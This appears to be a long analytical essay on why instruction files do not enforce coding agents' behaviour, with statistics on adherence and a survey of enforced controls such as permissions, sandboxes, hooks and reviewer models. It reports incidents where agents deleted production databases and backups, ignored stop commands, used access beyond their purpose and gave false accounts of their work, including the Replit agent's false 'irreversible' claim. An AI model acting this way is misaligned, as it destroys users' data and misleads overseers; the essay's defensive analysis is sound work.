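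The same arithmetic applies to research. The upper limit is 22% for an agent that never took the shortcut in 12 runs of the *Low-Cost Assays* tests, and 13% for the 21 uncontradicted reports of failure in *AgentSWE*.

Voria and colleagues found a sharp split between instructions that agents follow consistently and those they never follow. Across 2,053 instructions, the average compliance rate was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. However, each instruction had an average of only nine commits to check. If agents follow an instruction 90% of the time, there is a 39% chance that they will follow it in all nine commits. Agents therefore probably follow some instructions only usually, even though they seem to follow them always.

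The split is still a reason not to generalise from one instruction to another. A developer who sees an agent obey a naming convention every day might conclude that it obeys the whole file, including the line about production data. Voria and colleagues' results give little support for that conclusion, and they contain very little evidence about prohibitions of this kind. Of 99 security instructions that seemed checkable, the researchers could write a checking script for 48 and found relevant commits for only 18.

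We don't know how many clean runs developers want to see before they rely on an instruction. If 20 seems like plenty to them, as it well might, the mistake comes from their intuition about probability, and they would make it even if they understood perfectly how agents work.

### Repairs that get false credit

Suppose an agent follows an instruction 80% of the time, however the developer words it. After the agent deletes something without asking, the developer changes "ask before deleting" to "NEVER delete without asking". The next run still has an 80% chance of success, so the developer will probably see the agent comply and credit the capital letters.

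If 100 developers did this, the edit would seem to work immediately for about 80 of them. If the other 20 tried even stronger wording, it would seem to work for about 16. After two rounds, about 96 developers would have found wording that seemed to solve the problem, though none of the edits had any effect. On average, four clean runs would follow an edit before the next breach, which is long enough for a developer to blame that breach on something else.

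This is an example of regression to the mean. People tend to intervene when results are unusually bad, and the results then return to their average by themselves. Such swings can be large. When Qu and colleagues repeated their MiniMax test with a new random seed, overreach fell by more than two-thirds. Someone who had edited the prompt between the two runs could have credited the edit with the drop.

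Developers may also credit an edit to the file for an improvement that came from starting a new session, since adherence tends to decline over a session.

Developers are most likely to credit an edit wrongly when the agent already follows the instruction some of the time. If the agent never follows it, the next run fails too, and the developer learns that the edit didn't help. Wording can make a real difference, however, as Qu and colleagues found when they added a statement of scope.

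Developers could point to the rise in compliance that Cai and colleagues measured after rule updates. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the rise, because compliance should then have dipped just before the update, as developers reacted to a bad run. Instead, it was between 39% and 50% in each of the five commits before the update.

Even so, Cai and colleagues do not claim that the updates caused the rise, which may partly reflect developers' own edits. The study had no comparison group of unchanged rules, and it covered only rules where the project's files would show whether someone had complied.

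Few of the updates were likely to be repairs, and the researchers break down the compliance figures by the subject of the rule, not by the reason for changing it. The rise in compliance is therefore little evidence of whether rewording a rule after a breach works.

To find that out, a developer would have to keep running the old wording alongside the new one, with the same model, harness, task and starting files. The developer should start each run in a fresh session, assign its wording at random, fix the number of runs in advance, and judge success from logs or files instead of the agent's report. The comparison would need about 200 runs per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% adherence at the usual 5% significance level. McMillan's comparison of file layouts was on this scale, but few developers would do that many runs to test one sentence.

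### Copied rules and shared advice

Developers often start with text that other people or AI wrote. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, where respondents could choose several answers, 71.72% said they generated rules with AI and then refined them, 38.38% said they copied and modified rules from other projects or templates, and 35.35% said they wrote rules from scratch. One respondent's rules came mainly from "online sharing and company team research findings". Public collections such as cursor.directory offer rules for particular programming frameworks.

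Copying a template saves work, and a good one may cover problems a developer would have missed. But the copied text comes without the conditions in which it worked, if it ever did. How closely an agent follows a rule varies with the model, harness and task, so even a well-tested rule may perform differently in another project.

Sharing can also spread rules that only seemed to work by chance. Suppose 1,000 developers each try a useless rewording of a rule that their agents follow 80% of the time. About 107 of them will see the rule followed in all of their first ten runs. If those developers are the most likely to recommend their wording, a reader will find many sincere reports of success and few of failure. No study seems to have measured whether this happens with instruction files.

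Researchers' advice can also go further than their evidence. Cai and colleagues recommend specific rules with clear triggers, such as updating a particular documentation file whenever code in a certain folder changes. Their evidence is that compliance rose only slightly for rules about project documentation, which they describe as general. But their example from this category is quite specific, listing what the documentation must say about each part of an interface. The recommendation may well be right, but they did not test it by comparing specific and general versions of the same rule.

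Reading advice may make people more certain without making them more accurate. The three videos in Chen and colleagues' first experiment gave very different pictures of what a language model is, but participants who watched any of them were more confident in their ratings of language models' mental capacities than those who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7).

### What corrects a mistaken belief

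Experience can change some beliefs. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked some participants to rate the mental capacities of language models before answering the factual questions and others afterwards. In the group that saw the companion video, participants who had already used the model's answers gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning than those who rated the models first (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar in the tool group. These comparisons were exploratory, and there was no clear effect across all participants combined.

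Half of the answers in that experiment contradicted themselves on the screen, so participants could see the flaws. An agent's failure to follow an instruction is often harder to see. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent claimed to have fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. The user had to challenge the agent before it found that its new code threw away every database command. The user discovered the problem because the server error appeared regardless of what the agent reported, whereas a skipped test run may leave no such sign.

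Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its session, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The detector's underlying model caught 60% when simply asked to look for such claims. A developer who used such a check would get better evidence about each run, but would still need many runs to estimate an adherence rate.

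A developer who notices a breach may still believe that a well-written rule would bind the agent. They may conclude instead that the wording was too weak, the session too long or the model too old, and they may be right about all three. After several breaches, they may decide that the file enforces its rules unreliably, without realising that it doesn't enforce them at all.

One test on a copy of the database can settle that question even if months of ordinary use have not. The developer can give the agent its normal permissions and tell it to run the forbidden deletion there. If the deletion goes through, no fixed limit blocks that command.

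## How do mistaken beliefs lead to unsafe reliance?

A developer's mistaken belief that the harness enforces CLAUDE.md does harm only when it changes a decision, for instance when the developer skips a backup because it seems unnecessary. Researchers studied decisions of this kind long before AI agents existed, often in people who supervise automated machinery such as aircraft autopilots.

### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

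In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse of automation as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting or rejecting it when it would help. A developer who leaves an agent alone with the only copy of the customer records is misusing it in this sense, even without malice. Fixing every bug by hand after once seeing an agent delete a file may be disuse.

In a 2004 review, Lee and See linked both errors to trust. They treated trust as an attitude, and reliance as behaviour that trust influences but does not fully determine. People who trust automation more than its abilities justify tend towards misuse, and people who trust it less tend towards disuse. Appropriate reliance requires trust that matches what the automation can do. Trust should also distinguish between the automation's functions, which Lee and See called functional specificity. A developer with this kind of trust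 relies on an agent to follow the naming convention it always follows, but not to follow the rule about deletions.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes Lee and See's view that trust depends on a system's perceived performance, process and purpose, or roughly what it does, how it works and why someone built it. Twenty clean runs are evidence about performance, whereas the belief that the harness checks every command is about process. That belief is a more dangerous basis for trust because it gives users no reason to trust the system less on a new task or in a longer session.

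### From one sentence to a lost database

A mistaken belief about an instruction could lead to a serious loss. For example, a developer might trust the instruction "Never delete production data without asking me" and so see no harm in giving the agent an account that can delete that data. They might also stop reading the agent's commands, since the instruction seems to cover the dangerous ones, and keep no separate backup, because an unapproved deletion seems impossible.

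Several protections usually work better than one because they seldom all fail together. Suppose a restricted account would block 90% of mistaken deletions, an attentive developer would catch half of the rest, and a backup would reverse 98% of the deletions that still happened. If the protections fail independently, only one mistaken deletion in 1,000 is permanent (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02). But if a single false belief leads the developer to drop all three, every mistaken deletion is permanent.

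No study has followed developers through all four steps. The closest evidence on access and checking comes from Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, who interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. One engineer described realising during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. "It can do anything it wants," he said. (The agent was actually running on the researchers' server, but it would have had this ability on his own machine.)

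The engineers also checked less than their stated concerns would suggest. Most rated their trust in AI tools between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several had just described catching security flaws in AI-written code. Yet the paper says that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the agent, although one passage says 12 left it out. Only two caught security problems that the task description had not mentioned. One of them noticed that the agent's code let any user edit anyone else's profile.

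These engineers let problems through even though they didn't believe the agent was safe. One admitted to becoming "lazy with AI tools". Another was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't have been in his actual job, so the low stakes may explain some of the lapses. Mistaken beliefs are therefore only one reason people stop watching an agent, since some stop even while doubting it.

Bappy and colleagues discuss two engineers under the heading of restricting permissions. After repeated unwanted changes, one removed his agent's permission to write files. The other created a "configuration file" with rules about code style and error handling, and said it gave him more confidence in reviewing the output. From their description, this sounds like an instruction file, which would not have restricted what the agent could do. Grouping the two together suggests that even security researchers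 can easily miss the difference between instructions and permissions.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, an online platform where an agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a production database after nine days of work, including 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

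Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a file called replit.md prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was only text, although Fortune (2025) makes it sound like a setting by describing the system as being in a designated "code and action freeze". SaaStr says that Replit's architecture at the time could not enforce a freeze.

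SaaStr is most explicit about a different assumption, that Replit kept development and live data in separate databases. Replit used one database for both, so an agent working on the development version had direct access to the real records, with no control separating the two.

The agent then claimed that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, but that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. He later tried the rollback and recovered the data. The lasting harm was probably lost time and worry, but SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

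Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode for planning with the agent without changing code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read the production database through a copy but cannot change it. However, when a user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted tables and columns, so an agent's mistake in development could still reach the live data if the user publishes without noticing it.

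### Access that users may not have known about

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with all its volume-level backups, in about nine seconds. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the system for testing, when it used an access token for the hosting provider Railway that was meant for managing web domains. There was no visible sign that the token could also be used to delete production data.

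Afterwards the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." This suggests that it had received some rules, though Wang and colleagues do not say what they were. Whoever issued the token presumably assumed that it worked only for domains, but it had no such limit and also gave access to the backups.

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed the outage on user error in configuring access controls, not on AI.

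Amazon's explanation is compatible with Wang and colleagues' account, since correct access controls would have stopped the agent whatever it decided to do. The explanation doesn't cover why the agent chose such a drastic repair. Nobody appears to have told Kiro not to delete the environment, so the deletion did not break an instruction. Amazon did enforce a control, but it did not cover an agent acting with that engineer's access. The company tightened its review requirements afterwards.

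In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) at Meta, watched an AI agent start deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source and runs on the user's own computer. She repeatedly told it to stop, but "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She seems to have expected that telling the agent to stop would work. The inbox experiment on context compaction reproduced a similar situation.

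In the Replit, PocketOS and Kiro incidents, the clearest mistake was about what the agent could access. An agent may already have wide access that the developer doesn't know about, which leaves the instruction as the only protection. A loss can therefore begin this way, as well as with a developer who grants wide access because they trust an instruction.

### When the stop command is just another instruction

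Wang and colleagues discuss the PocketOS, Kiro and inbox cases in a study of 695 incidents from two public databases, as they stood in June 2026. They sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and one incident could fall under several. The most common, with 261 incidents (38%), was "boundary violation", in which an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated.

Many of the 261 did not involve agents in the sense of models that use tools to work through a task, because the study also counts chatbots, voice assistants and image generators. One image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Wang and colleagues classified 91 of the boundary violations as high autonomy, meaning that the system took the lead instead of involving the user at each step. In one of these, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap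 eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

In 81 incidents, people could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. In 42, somebody recognised a problem and tried to intervene but did not regain control. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. An Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at 2 am in a German man's empty flat. He could not silence it, and it stopped only when the police unplugged it.

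Wang and colleagues point out that users often expressed a limit through the same channel as their other instructions, so it had no special force. A stop message in the chat has the same weakness. People who regained control usually did so from outside the conversation, for instance by ending the process. A user who plans to watch an agent and intervene when necessary therefore needs to stay near a stop control that works regardless of what the model does.

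Such a control also has to work in time. In 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, compared with 6 of the other 453 (1%). The definitions explain part of this difference, because a user who takes part in every step has more chances to intervene. Still, it shows why watching the agent would have done little to protect PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds.

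These counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they do not measure how often agents fail. Severe cases are more likely to reach the databases, and failures that companies handle privately seldom do. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records outside their search results and found 23 more qualifying incidents, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

They also argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure without preventing it, since all 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Their data don't establish this, because a failure mode could occur at both levels and still be far rarer or far less harmful when a person takes part in each step.

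### Regret over an action the user requested

Even when an agent does what it was told, the user may find they expected a safeguard they never asked for. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including drafting and sending an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky about the task.

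Participants rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 out of 5 for the email, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for the other tasks. They did not react this way to the task with the highest stakes, choosing the right version of an assignment to submit, where the agent only recommended a file and the student could check it before doing anything.

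Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without further authorisation. They say the email went beyond what participants had authorised, which is debatable because the task was to send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought "a guardrail" should make it wait for a review.

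The student apparently expected a confirmation step that neither the instruction nor the software provided. Although 15 of the 20 students had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns about agents beforehand, these general concerns did not prepare them for what this agent did with an email.

The study does not show that the missing preview alone caused the drop in trust. Students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email task, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 on the other tasks, so they may have trusted it less partly because they thought it did worse. Everyone completed the tasks in the same order, and the email was the only task that affected another person. The students knew that the email went to a test account, and Pochampally and colleagues reasonably suggest that the reaction would be stronger with a real professor.

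### What a tested backup is worth

A small error about how reliably an agent follows an instruction can lead to a bad decision about backups. Suppose an agent has 200 occasions a year when it could delete production data without asking, and it follows the instruction to ask first on 99.9% of them. The expected number of unapproved deletions is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

Suppose also that losing the database would cost the company $500,000, while restoring it from a working backup would cost $10,000 in staff time and interrupted service. An untested backup has a 70% chance of working, and one that the company regularly tests has a 98% chance. These figures are invented. The average cost of a deletion with a tested backup is 0.98 × $10,000 + 0.02 × $500,000 = $19,800, and the other rows follow in the same way:

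| Protection | Average cost of one deletion | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Untested backup | $157,000 | $31,400 |
| Tested backup | $19,800 | $3,960 |

The tested backup reduces the expected loss by $96,040 a year. If it costs $12,000 a year to maintain, it is clearly worth having.

Now suppose the developer believes that the agent follows the instruction 99.99% of the time. They would expect to lose only $10,000 a year without a backup and $396 with one. The backup would seem to save $9,604, less than it costs, so a careful developer would decide against it. By overestimating the adherence rate by only 0.09 percentage points, they have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

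Improving the instruction would help less than adding a backup. Even if better wording halved the failure rate, the expected loss without a backup would still be $50,000. A backup also matters more to a small company than the expected loss suggests, because a $500,000 loss once in several decades might still put it out of business.

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot damage the backup. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database and the backups together, so a successful backup test the day before would have been falsely reassuring. Backups also do not help with some kinds of harm. For example, restoring a database cannot make leaked records private again. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that exported 45,000 customer records from a financial company, and another that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed.

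### Did a mistaken belief cause the loss?

To blame a loss on a mistaken belief, one has to show that the user held the belief, that knowing the truth would have changed what they did, and that this change would have prevented the loss. Incident reports usually contain little evidence of anything beyond the loss itself, so an incident alone doesn't prove that the user misunderstood their instructions.

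The Replit case has the best evidence, and it is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had complained of rogue changes and overwritten code before the deletion, so he had reason to doubt that the agent would obey. He also gave it eleven warnings in capitals, which suggests he had noticed that the earlier ones did not work. But a news report in the AI Incident Database says he tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, after the deletion. He wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps only after that freeze failed. He seems to have doubted the agent but still assumed that some form of freeze was possible.

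Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known better how AI systems "lie", "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database. By his account, his mistaken belief about the agent's honesty affected the recovery but not the deletion. If he had known about the shared database, however, he might have protected the live data by moving it first.

Haste and fatigue are other possible explanations. SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work in nine days, or over 11 hours a day, and a tired person may skip a backup they know they need. The published descriptions of the PocketOS and Kiro cases include too little about what the people involved were thinking to distinguish ignorance from haste.

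Users may also knowingly accept a risk. Lemkin was using Replit again by 19 July, and SFist (2025) reported a week later that he was still using it, after what he called "mega improvements". In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people who felt that chatbots let them do more kept using them despite serious errors. One small-business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. A lawyer in Germany used chatbots for translation but noted that their wrong answers could be very hard to recognise.

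These people relied on chatbots for text, not to control a database. They also described their choices afterwards, when people may naturally present a mistake as a calculated risk. But their accounts make it plausible that some agent users know instructions can fail and accept the risk because they value the help. Whether their reliance is unsafe then depends on the possible harm and on who suffers it, which may include people who did not agree to the risk, such as customers whose records are deleted.

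Mittal and colleagues studied 73 experienced users and found that those who had encountered a type of failure were more willing to keep delegating than those who had only imagined it, by almost a full point on a five-point scale. They also thought the failure was easier to notice. Experience may teach people how to manage failures, or mild failures may make people complacent about severe ones. The study recruited frequent users, so people who had stopped using agents after a bad failure were unlikely to take part.

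An experiment could directly test whether mistaken beliefs cause unsafe reliance. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of developers that nothing enforces their instruction files, then count how many in each half restrict the agent's access or make a backup. The result is hard to predict, because Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about language models with short videos but hardly changed how often they accepted a model's answers.

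### Distrust that forgoes useful work

Developers can also trust agents too little. Two of the engineers in the study by Bappy and colleagues avoided the debugging task, one because he did not trust AI to debug and the other because the problem was not fully specified. Of the five others who chose that task, one asked the agent after it had fixed the bug whether any security concerns remained, and the agent raised a risk he had not considered.

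This success doesn't prove that the two who declined were wrong. Refusing to delegate counts as disuse only if the agent would have been worth using with the checks available, which depends on the codebase and the engineer. Debugging is a promising task to delegate because a developer can review the proposed change before accepting it. An engineer who refuses all debugging help because an agent might break something could let it propose fixes but not apply them.

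Close supervision can also waste the time an agent was supposed to save. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. They also found 81 complaints about agents that asked for permission unnecessarily and 276 about agents that failed to ask before a consequential action. Participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a five-point scale. This suggests that experienced users will tolerate some interruption, though it doesn't show how much.

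After their session with OpenClaw, 9 of the 20 students in Pochampally and colleagues' study said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, while 7 would use it for many everyday tasks. Limiting use to low-risk tasks may be sensible when an agent sends emails without a preview. It would become disuse if the students kept avoiding email tasks after a new version reliably showed them a draft first.

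The backup example shows what excessive distrust can cost. Suppose the agent's work is worth $60,000 a year to the company. Without a backup, the expected loss of $100,000 exceeds that benefit, and the company would be right not to use the agent with this access. With a tested backup, the benefit is $44,040 more than the cost of the backup and the remaining expected loss combined, so a developer who still refused to use the agent would give up that amount each year on average.

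Developers can also trust instructions too little. A clear statement of scope takes little effort to write and reduced overreach in the tests by Qu and colleagues, but a developer who learns that no software enforces CLAUDE.md might decide that writing prohibitions is pointless. In the example, an agent that followed the instruction 99% of the time instead of 99.9% would cause two deletions a year, and even with the tested backup the expected loss would rise from $3,960 to $39,600.

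## Which controls provide a guarantee, and how far does it reach?

Better wording may make an agent less likely to delete data without asking, but only a control outside the model can guarantee that it won't. A developer needs to know which actions such a control prevents and under what conditions, but vendors don't always state both together.

### What vendors say is enforced

Anthropic is the most explicit. Its *How Claude remembers your project* describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and tells developers to use a hook when they want to block an action whatever Claude decides. It advises organisations to put sandbox isolation and blocks on tools, commands and file paths in the settings. Coding style and "data handling and compliance reminders" go in CLAUDE.md, which is "not a hard enforcement layer".

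Some of the wording around this list could still mislead. The sample text for an organisation-wide CLAUDE.md includes "Never push directly to main" (the branch that holds the official version of the code), a prohibition that software could enforce. Anthropic also says that individual users cannot exclude this file, which "ensures organization-wide instructions always apply". The phrase can only mean that the text always reaches the model.

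A developer has to read two OpenAI pages to learn which Codex controls are enforced. On the first, OpenAI calls the contents of AGENTS.md "guidance" but doesn't mention that nothing enforces them, and one sample file contains "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel." OpenAI suggests checking the setup by asking Codex to summarise its instructions, which shows only that Codex has loaded them. The second page, *Agent approvals & security*, covers the enforced limits. It describes a sandbox mode that sets what Codex can technically do and an approval policy that sets when it must ask. Duke University's guide to Codex, *Introduction and Control Model*, explicitly separates the two kinds of control, recommending the configuration file and command rules for enforceable boundaries, and AGENTS.md for behaviour and style.

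Cursor's rules files are also text for the model, as Cai and colleagues describe. A search found no equally clear statement about enforcement from Cursor, or from GitHub about its Copilot agent, though such statements may exist.

### Withheld credentials and narrow accounts

The most dependable way to stop an agent from deleting production data is to give it only accounts that lack permission to delete that data. A database checks each command against the permissions of the account that sent it, so nobody can delete records through an account without that permission. This holds only if the database applies permissions correctly and the account has only the permissions its owner thinks it has.

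At PocketOS, the token meant for web domains had permissions far beyond that purpose. Smaller gaps are also easy to leave, because databases control related actions separately. An agent whose account cannot delete customer records may still be able to change them, and overwriting a record with blanks loses the data just as deleting it would.

The agent must also have no other credentials within reach. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, describe software that runs coding agents in containers, which isolate programs from the rest of a computer. They argue that no secret should be available anywhere the agent can move freely, including the key that gives the agent access to its own language model. One way to keep that key hidden from the agent is to have a separate program outside the container add it to each request.

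The cloud version of Codex lets a setup phase use secrets, for example to install software, and removes them before the agent starts work. The agent cannot use these secrets unless the setup phase left a copy behind.

### Sandboxes

UT Austin course slides on agent permissions distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask for permission. A sandbox limits what the agent can touch, and the same limits apply to any program that the agent's command starts. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or connection, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent worded the command.

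On a developer's own machine, Codex by default lets commands write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and gives them no network access. A command that runs inside this sandbox therefore cannot connect to a remote production database unless someone has changed the network setting.

Developers can easily allow more access through that setting than they need. A developer who turns on network access so that the agent can download one package opens the network to every destination, unless they also turn on a separate feature that restricts traffic to listed addresses. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under the sandbox, so the developer can check whether a harmless request gets through.

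The other common problem is that a control may not cover every tool an agent uses. The Codex sandbox, for example, doesn't cover tools from MCP servers. OpenAI says that destructive calls to these tools "always require approval when the tool advertises a destructive annotation", but whoever made the tool supplies the annotation, so the assurance depends on that person labelling it correctly.

The University of Vermont warns of a similar gap in Claude Code, where an agent can reach files through built-in file tools or shell commands, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. According to Anthropic, permission rules for files cover the built-in tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not every program that might open a file. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. A developer who wants to keep a file private should therefore use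 both permission rules and the sandbox.

Vyskočil and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the host computer, its operating system and the software that isolates the container can be trusted. They treat the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted, and they do not claim to prevent an escape from the container.

Even a perfect sandbox allows everything inside its boundary. An agent confined to a project folder can still delete the files in that folder.

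### Rules and hooks in the harness

Claude Code checks each tool call against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and the first match decides the outcome. A deny rule for a whole tool hides that tool from the model, while a narrower rule blocks only matching calls. Claude Code will not run a call that matches a valid deny rule unless something else in the setup overrides the rule. In some setups, an installed extension can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse. Organisations can deploy managed settings that users cannot override and that, by default, such extensions cannot override either.

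A rule about a shell command guarantees more about the command's text than about its effect. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Vyskočil and colleagues reject command lists as a security measure, because agents find other ways to do the same thing. That is a good reason not to rely on such a rule alone, but the rule takes little effort to add and can still prevent accidents in which the agent uses the ordinary command.

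Configuration errors can leave a developer without a working rule. Claude Code ignores a file named .claudeignore, although the name suggests that it hides files from the agent. It also accepts a rule that names the Write tool and a particular folder, but the rule has no effect because Claude Code checks file changes against rules for the Edit tool.

Two correct settings can also combine in an unexpected way. If a developer requires approval for all shell commands and later turns on the sandbox, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because it treats the sandbox as a substitute for the general approval prompt. Rules that require approval for particular commands, such as one for publishing code, still apply.

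A hook can make checks that a text pattern cannot. Before a tool call runs, the harness passes it to the developer's script, which might look up the database address in a list and refuse the call. Compaction does not affect the script because it is outside the context window, as Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* notes. A refusal blocks the call as long as the harness has loaded the hook, passes it the call and receives the refusal in a valid form.

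Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks as "deterministic control". The guide *Agentic Software Engineering* disputes this because the agent continues if a hook's script returns an error or times out. Hooks are deterministic in when they run, because the harness starts a loaded hook at a fixed point without waiting for the model to choose it, but a script that crashes may not block anything.

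OpenAI's *Hooks* calls a hook of this kind in Codex "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", partly because Codex does not pass it every tool call. In Claude Code, a hook can enforce "ask me first" by forcing an approval prompt. According to OpenAI's documentation as of mid-2026, Codex does not let a hook request approval, so it reports an error and continues with the call. A developer who moved a working hook from Claude Code to Codex could therefore lose the protection, unless another control stopped the deletion.

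Hooks can also be inactive. Codex skips a hook whose definition has changed until somebody reviews it, and displays a warning at startup. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a troubleshooting mode that disables a developer's hooks and CLAUDE.md but leaves permissions working normally. In that mode, a prohibition would still hold if it were written as a permission rule, but not as a hook.

### Checks before merging, and copies kept elsewhere

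An agent can also do damage through the code it writes. Services that host code can block a change from the main branch until it passes required tests, provided that the agent's account cannot change or skip the requirement. One test might reject any change that would remove a table from the live database. That would help if releasing a new version of an app automatically applies such changes to the live database, but it would not stop a deletion command that the agent sends directly to the database.

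OpenAI recommends tests and linters (programs that scan code for known problems) for checks that software can make exactly, and written rules, applied by a reviewing model, for checks that need judgement. In its example, a rule in AGENTS.md protects the name of an event that other OpenAI software listens for, even though the event is officially experimental. The reviewing model can detect that renaming the event would break that software, but it can also miss this.

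Backups and version history can rule out permanent loss, though not the deletion itself, if the copy is complete, restoring it works, and the agent cannot reach it. At PocketOS, the agent could reach the backups. Codex makes the .git folder, which holds a project's version history, read-only to sandboxed commands, and OpenAI advises developers to commit often so that they can undo changes in small steps. Version history covers only what somebody committed, which would not normally include customer records.

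The age of the copy matters too. If a company backs up its database at midnight and the agent deletes the database at 5 pm, the backup is missing 17 hours of new records.

### Why a reviewing model gives no guarantee

Software can require a second model's approval before an agent acts, but it cannot ensure that the second model judges correctly. In Codex, a developer can send approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of answering them personally. The action runs only if the reviewer approves it, so it does not run if the reviewer fails or runs out of time. OpenAI claims only that the reviewer blocks "many" seriously harmful actions.

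OpenAI plausibly argues that a separate reviewer should help. Training the main agent to complete tasks pushes it toward treating an approval boundary as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Vyskočil and colleagues object that someone who can trick one agent into a malicious action might be able to trick two. Both points can be true, and how much the reviewer helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

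Suppose the main agent would make 0.2 unapproved deletions a year, as in the earlier backup example. A reviewer that misses 5% of them reduces this to 0.01, or one every 100 years. But suppose that in half of the dangerous cases, nothing in the command or its surroundings shows that the database is live. If the reviewer misses 80% of those and 5% of the others, it misses 42.5% overall. The expected number is then 0.085 a year, or about one every 12 years. That is less than half the original rate, but more than eight times the 0.01 expected if the reviewer missed only 5% of all cases.

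OpenAI explains that the reviewer also does not run for routine actions that the sandbox already allows. If the developer has allowed access to the live database from the sandbox, a deletion there may never reach the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who face too many reviews of ordinary actions to adjust the sandbox boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

Users may not know when a model is deciding whether an action needs their approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and a log marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission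 from their request.

Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes reviews actions under this setting without notifying the user. Claude's explanation is weak evidence for that, because it could be a guess and the researchers could not inspect the software. The log is better evidence that the setting did not guarantee a prompt, at least at that time. Codex, by contrast, offered review by a model as an explicit option, off by default. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required permission.

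### From a sentence to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems that let individual users set limits on agents. They distinguish between specifying a policy, deriving an internal version of it and enforcing that version. A user might specify a policy in ordinary language, choose from fixed options or write structured rules. The system might then translate the policy using a fixed procedure or a language model, and enforce the result with ordinary code, with a model or by asking the user.

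Six of the 21 systems accept policies written in ordinary language. Another five predict a policy from context, such as the user's request, so the user doesn't have to write one. By Michael and Roesner's count, twelve of the 21 enforce their policies deterministically. Three of these twelve ask the user, in which case the software guarantees only that nothing runs until the user answers.

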